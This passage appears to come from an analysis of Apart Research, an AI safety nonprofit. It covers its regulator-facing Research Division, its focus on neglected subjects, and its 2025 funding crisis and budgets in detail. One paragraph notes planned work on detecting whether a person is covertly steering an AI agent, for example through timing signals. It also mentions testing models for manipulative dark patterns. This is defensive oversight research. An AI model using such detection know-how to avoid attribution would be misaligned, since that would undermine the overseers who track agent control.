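The Division has published little so far. Apart says that it has co-authored a paper with the AI Office in the journal *Science*, contributed to three of the four working groups on the EU's code of practice for AI developers, and sits on the AI Act's Advisory Forum. These suggest access to regulators but don't show how good the Division's tests are. The Division may continue to publish little because of its contract. Keeping tests private makes sense because a company could train its models to pass public ones, but it also prevents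 other researchers from finding mistakes like those Apart's team looked for in CyberSecEval.

Apart calls the Division's work "independent" but adds that conversations with AI Office staff inform it. The Division is independent of the AI companies, but less so of the regulator, which is its client and has an interest in evidence that will stand up in an enforcement case.

### The case for neglected subjects

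In 2025 Kran said Apart's agenda was to explore subjects that too few people study. The usual argument for this is that the first few researchers on a subject find more than the next few on a crowded one. This approach also suits Apart's methods, because a weekend event with a few hundred people is a cheap way to find out whether a subject is worth studying further.

Kran conceded that this policy may mean Apart gets less attention within AI safety. He also thought that organisations with a single technical agenda raise money more easily, and that Apart could have appealed more to funders by working on popular subjects with open calls for proposals. He declined to do so because it went against Apart's idea of how it does good.

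Rejection by funders did not trouble him much in principle. He pointed out that many early investors turned down Airbnb and Amazon, and that Katalin Karikó, whose research led to the mRNA vaccines, was repeatedly refused grants. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because people tend to forget the ideas that deserved rejection. Experts sometimes neglect a subject because they have studied it and found little. Newcomers struggle to tell such subjects from ones that experts have overlooked, and in Apart's programmes they have little contact with the senior researchers who could.

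Apart did not always follow the policy. It published on interpretability when that was already one of the most popular subjects in AI safety, which Kran attributed to the research director's interests. Who led the research seems to have mattered at least as much as how neglected the subject was.

Manipulation fit the policy better when Apart took it up than it does now. Kran and colleagues wrote then that no one had yet measured dark patterns in language models quantitatively. Google, FAR.AI and others now test models for manipulation or harmful persuasion, and the Commission is paying for more tests. But few people will do this testing for a regulator without also working for the companies under test, and Apart can fairly say that it is filling that gap.

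Even so, the Research Division departs from what Kran described. It has one technical agenda and works under a contract that Apart won through an open call, which makes it much closer to the kind of organisation he said had an easier time with funders. This may well be the right choice, since tests that have to survive a legal challenge take years of work by the same people, and Apart's earlier habit of moving on to the next neglected subject would not produce them.

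The rest of Apart still works on a range of topics. Kran returned to speak at its January 2026 Sprint on manipulation. According to Apart Research's *Neutralizing Dark Patterns in LLMs*, he spoke about how to detect dark patterns and remove them before a model's release. But the Sprints at the end of the year are about AI agents. The December one is about telling who, if anyone, is steering an agent, which Apart says nobody can yet do reliably. Software that detects AI-written text doesn't help, since an AI wrote the text in every case. One idea is to look at timing, because an agent acting alone may keep to a schedule, while one directed by a person acts after a delay consistent with that person sending it a message. Apart is also hiring a researcher on AI cyber threats.

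Between late October and early December 2026, Apart added a third programme, Grand Challenges, to its website alongside the Sprints and Fellowships. Apart describes it as research programmes on hard open problems in AI safety. The description does not limit it to manipulation, so Apart may be making room for longer work on other subjects too.

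## How Apart is funded and why it nearly closed in 2025

Apart does not charge programme participants, so it relies mostly on grants, donations and sponsorship. Much of this money has come from a few funders that specialise in AI safety, and in June 2025 Apart came within weeks of running out.

### Where the money came from

Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work, recommended two early grants to Apart totalling $130,050 for four hackathons, or about $32,500 per hackathon. In 2023 Apart asked donors on Manifund for $50,000 for five hackathons, or $10,000 per hackathon. Organisations such as the Cooperative AI Foundation also sponsored or commissioned particular projects for $1,000 to $20,000 each.

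Around the end of 2023, Apart needed $164,000 to keep going for six months and wanted another $84,000 to grow. It applied for $59,000 of this to ACX Grants, a programme run by the blogger Scott Alexander. It said that in the worst case, its other applications would not cover salaries and its leaders would have to seek grants as individuals. Alexander gave Apart the full $59,000, making an exception to his rule against funding AI alignment projects that year. In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024), he promised to stick to the rule after this grant.

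Apart's largest single grant with a publicly known amount is $294,000 for general support. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists it. In that round, twelve recommenders estimated how much good extra money would do at each applicant, and the funder, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, then decided how far to defer to each recommender. Apart's whole grant came from the main track, which had six recommenders. One of them was Alexander, who therefore took part in two of Apart's grant decisions in one year, although his rating of Apart in the SFF round is not public.

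The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce risks to humanity's long-term future, also supported Apart, including in 2024. Neither Apart's appeals nor Kran's later account of the crisis includes how much the fund gave. In late 2024 Kran and colleagues reported that Apart had raised over $500,000 in twelve months from sources including this fund, the Foresight Institute and ACX Grants.

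Apart raised about $680,000 in the year before the crisis and named the sources as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Open Philanthropy. If the $294,000 was part of that total, the other two funders gave about $386,000 between them.

### Why project grants did not pay the staff

Kran said in 2025 that Apart had little difficulty raising money for particular research projects. Later that year, for example, one of its teams won £60,000 from the UK AI Security Institute with Apart's help. Apart may spend such grants only on the named project, so they can cover computing time or conference travel, but not the salary of the person who runs the Sprints or of a manager who looks after ten other teams.

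Apart's staff mostly supported other people's projects, so research grants were harder to use for their salaries than at an organisation with a single technical agenda, where most staff work on the project the grant pays for. Apart already used research grants for computing, travel and stipends where it could, so it needed general support mainly for salaries.

Kran named only three established funders that would give general support for field-building: Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. With so few funders, one rejection could cost Apart a large part of its income.

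### Growth and a rejection

Apart's requests to donors give an idea of how fast its plans grew.

| Period | Total sought | Per month | Staff costs per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024, without growth | $164,000 | $27,300 | $17,500 |
| December 2024 to March 2025 | $452,000 | $113,000 | $71,000 |
| Twelve months from mid-2025 | $954,800 | $79,600 | $57,600 |

These figures are what Apart hoped to raise, not what it spent. By late 2024 it had eight full-time staff and was asking for nearly as much for four months as it had raised in the previous twelve. In that request it called itself "a safe bet". Its income over the following months was far too low for it to have spent $113,000 a month for long.

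Kran later explained that Apart had planned its size by assuming its 2022 to 2024 funding trend would continue. He expected funding for AI safety to keep rising as AI became more capable and the problem more urgent, but Apart's own funding did not keep rising.

Apart then applied to the Long-Term Future Fund again. Kran was confident because Apart had done better than expected with its previous grant, but the fund turned it down. By his account, the person handling the application rated it second-highest among their grants and rejected it only because the fund was short of money and the request was large. Open Philanthropy had also given less than Apart hoped. Funders took a long time to answer, so Apart had only weeks of money left by the time it learned their decisions.

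### The appeal for $954,800

In June 2025 Apart Research asked the public for enough money to run for twelve months. Eight full-time staff would cost $691,200, an average of $86,400 each. Programmes would cost $156,000, nearly two-thirds of it for travel, conferences, meals and accommodation. Indirect costs would be another $107,600, including $47,600 for Ashgro, its fiscal sponsor.

Salaries alone would therefore have cost more than the $680,000 Apart had raised in the previous year. To meet its whole budget, Apart had to raise about $275,000 more than it had that year. Kran said that Apart's general-support grants had ranged from $90,000 to $400,000, so a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund might have covered the difference.

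Apart said that $120,000 would let it keep some presence in the field and develop its automated tools, but it would still have to cut staff and all its programmes. It said it needed $238,700 to continue its research and events for three months, and $477,400 to continue until the end of the year.

An early copy of the campaign page shows ten people offering a total of $346, in amounts from $10 to $60. Manifund would not release any money until offers reached $10,000.

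The campaign reportedly raised $619,921, or 65% of its goal. This figure comes from an aggregator site, so it is less certain than Apart's own figures. At the planned spending of $79,600 a month, the money would have lasted about 7.8 months, until roughly February 2026.

The campaign kept Apart open, but by November 2025 Apart had about four full-time staff, fewer than it had asked donors to help it keep. Halving total spending on salaries, with other costs unchanged, would have cut the budget to about $50,800 a month, and $619,921 would then have lasted just over a year. Apart may have stayed small to make the money last, though some people may also have left because their jobs looked insecure.

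In a reply to a donor, Apart Research said that Kran had become chairman of the board and interim chief executive, and that his main task was to find his successor. He was therefore still running Apart for a time after the appeal listed him as an advisor. Apart also called Seldon a "for-profit sister organization" and said it was reorganising its own work, with more frequent Sprints, quarterly research workshops and changes to its academic work.

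### The questions about Apart's management

A supporter who had taken part in a hackathon and given Apart about $300 the previous December wrote the forum post *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding*. The supporter asked whether major funders had abruptly withdrawn, why Apart had no cash reserve and whether it had hired eight people too quickly.

One commenter suspected that Open Philanthropy had stopped funding Apart and that other funders had followed. Kran denied this. He said Open Philanthropy had not withdrawn any funding, had made a few smaller grants that were pivotal for Apart, and had always provided a minority of its funding. He found it hard to understand why Open Philanthropy would not support Apart's growth.

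He did not explain why Apart had no savings, but said that other AI safety organisations also depend on a few funders and face sudden gaps. Apart's budgets suggest that building savings was not a priority. The late-2024 request included a buffer of $39,000, about ten days of planned spending, and the 2025 budget included no buffer.

There are reasons to keep little in reserve. Funders may hesitate to give to an organisation with a year's money in the bank when others are about to close, and someone who thinks dangerous AI is near will want to spend now. But staff cannot easily plan their lives with so little money in reserve, and Apart was asking fellows to commit to projects lasting several months. Even a three-month reserve would have given Apart time to look for other funders after the rejection.

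Kran conceded much more about growth. He listed seven things Apart could have done better:

- follow the finances of the foundations it relied on;
- count less on funding to rise with AI progress;
- avoid growing in line with the trend of past grants, and perhaps stay at its mid-2024 size for longer;
- spend more time with funders in San Francisco and London;
- tell more people in AI safety about its results;
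- approach donors outside the field, which he said usually takes two years to pay off;
- rely less on its own past results to predict what funders would do.

He then wrote that "we've acted as well as we could". This is hard to reconcile with the list. Apart could not have known that the Long-Term Future Fund would reject its application, but it had known since its ACX application that it might not find money for salaries. It could have delayed some hiring until the next large grant was certain. Kran said in his defence that Apart's budget had grown by no more than 50% in a year, and he argued that the speed of AI development was a reason not to stay small.

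Kran also blamed the way funders review applications. He thought Open Philanthropy hadn't examined Apart's application in enough depth, and that reviewers often raised doubts only after deciding, when Apart could have answered them earlier. A form that allows 200 words on field-building leaves out most of what an organisation does. He said funders were usually excited when he spoke with them at length, but that this rarely happened, partly because of a shortage of grantmaking staff.

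Neither Open Philanthropy nor the Long-Term Future Fund appears to have published its side. Kran may well be right that a short review missed something, but people are often encouraging in conversation about projects they do not intend to fund. If the size of the request was the only obstacle to one of its reviewer's favourite applications, the Long-Term Future Fund could have offered part of the money. Kran did not say whether it did. The reviewers may also have doubted how much Apart changed its participants' careers, and Apart's own data could not settle this.

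He also complained, more broadly, that people in AI safety had grown used to early money from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Open Philanthropy, and tended to let projects close if Open Philanthropy did not fund them. Charities in other fields employ teams who spend years courting wealthy donors. Apart would have needed such a team in place well before 2025 for it to help.

### What a donation buys

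Apart has quoted donors several sets of prices. Kran and colleagues gave the first in late 2024, and Apart Research gave the most recent in November 2025.

| | Late 2024 | June 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Sprint | $2,000–12,000 | about $16,700 | $12,500 |
| One Sprint participant | from $30 | about $67 | about $42 or less |
| One Studio participant | not given | not given | $1,000 |
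| One fellow | $3,303 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| One paper | $7,266 | $25,000 | not given |

The late-2024 figures for fellows and papers cover only direct costs, which probably explains part of the rise. But the cost per paper more than tripled in about six months, and the earlier figure already included some staff support and an allowance for teams that fail to publish.

The $42 figure is $12,500 divided by 300, the minimum number of people Apart said a hackathon would reach. Its first 45 hackathons averaged about 111 participants, though recent ones were much larger. If the 300 are sign-ups and the same share fail to attend as in Mexico, the cost is closer to $68 per attendee.

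Dividing Apart's whole $954,800 budget by the 10 to 15 papers it planned to publish gives much higher figures of $64,000–95,000 per paper. These overstate the cost of a paper, because the same money also pays for Sprints and for training people who never publish.

A fairer check is to compare the budget with the cost of a full year of programmes. In June 2025 Apart expected 200 Sprint participants a month, which at $67 each would cost about $160,000 a year. It also wanted at least 30 fellows at any time. Since fellowships last three to six months, that means 60 to 120 fellows a year, costing $300,000–600,000. The Studio had taken 40 people in about six months, so a full year would add roughly $80,000. The total is between $540,000 and $840,000, which leaves $115,000–415,000 of the budget. Some of that would pay for work not on the price list, such as fundraising, the staff's own research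 and advice to policymakers.

Apart argues that an extra participant costs less than its quoted prices, which are averages over recent groups. This is convincing for Sprints, because the website, judging process and talks already exist, and Apart says it could take two to three times as many people for little more money. It is less convincing for the Fellowship, where each team needs a manager's time. Apart said it was already at capacity and asked for about $90,000 to hire another research project manager. That is the quoted price of 18 fellows, so extra fellows would cost less than the quoted price only if the new manager could take on more than 18 of them a year.

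In June 2025, the full budget mattered more to a donor than any of these prices, because if Apart hadn't raised it, there might have been no Sprints or fellowships to add people to. By November Apart had survived, so the cost of adding people was the better guide for donors.

### Who pays for the larger team

In November 2025 Apart hoped to hire three people for 2026: the research project manager, a communications specialist for about $80,000 and an engineer for about $100,000 to help teams with their research. It has since roughly doubled its staff, but mostly by hiring for the Research Division.

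These hires are probably much more expensive. Even the lowest salary Apart advertised for research scientists, $130,000, is 50% above the average it budgeted per person in 2025. If the Division's five scientists and engineers all earn at least that much, they cost Apart at least $650,000 a year, which is well above its share of the EU contract.

Another possible source is the Foresight Institute, which had funded Apart before. Foresight's *Jaime Raldua Veuthey* lists an Apart Fellowship for 2026, under San Francisco and Berlin, in which researchers work full-time and in person for six to eight weeks. The listing probably reflects some form of support, but it gives no amount. If a grant for this fellowship is restricted, it would do little to pay the Research Division's salaries.

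Most of the money for the new team must therefore come from somewhere else, and Apart does not appear to have said where. The hires fit Kran's view that research money is easier to find than money for field-building. A large grant for work on manipulation could pay for several scientists and still leave Apart short of general support for its Sprints.
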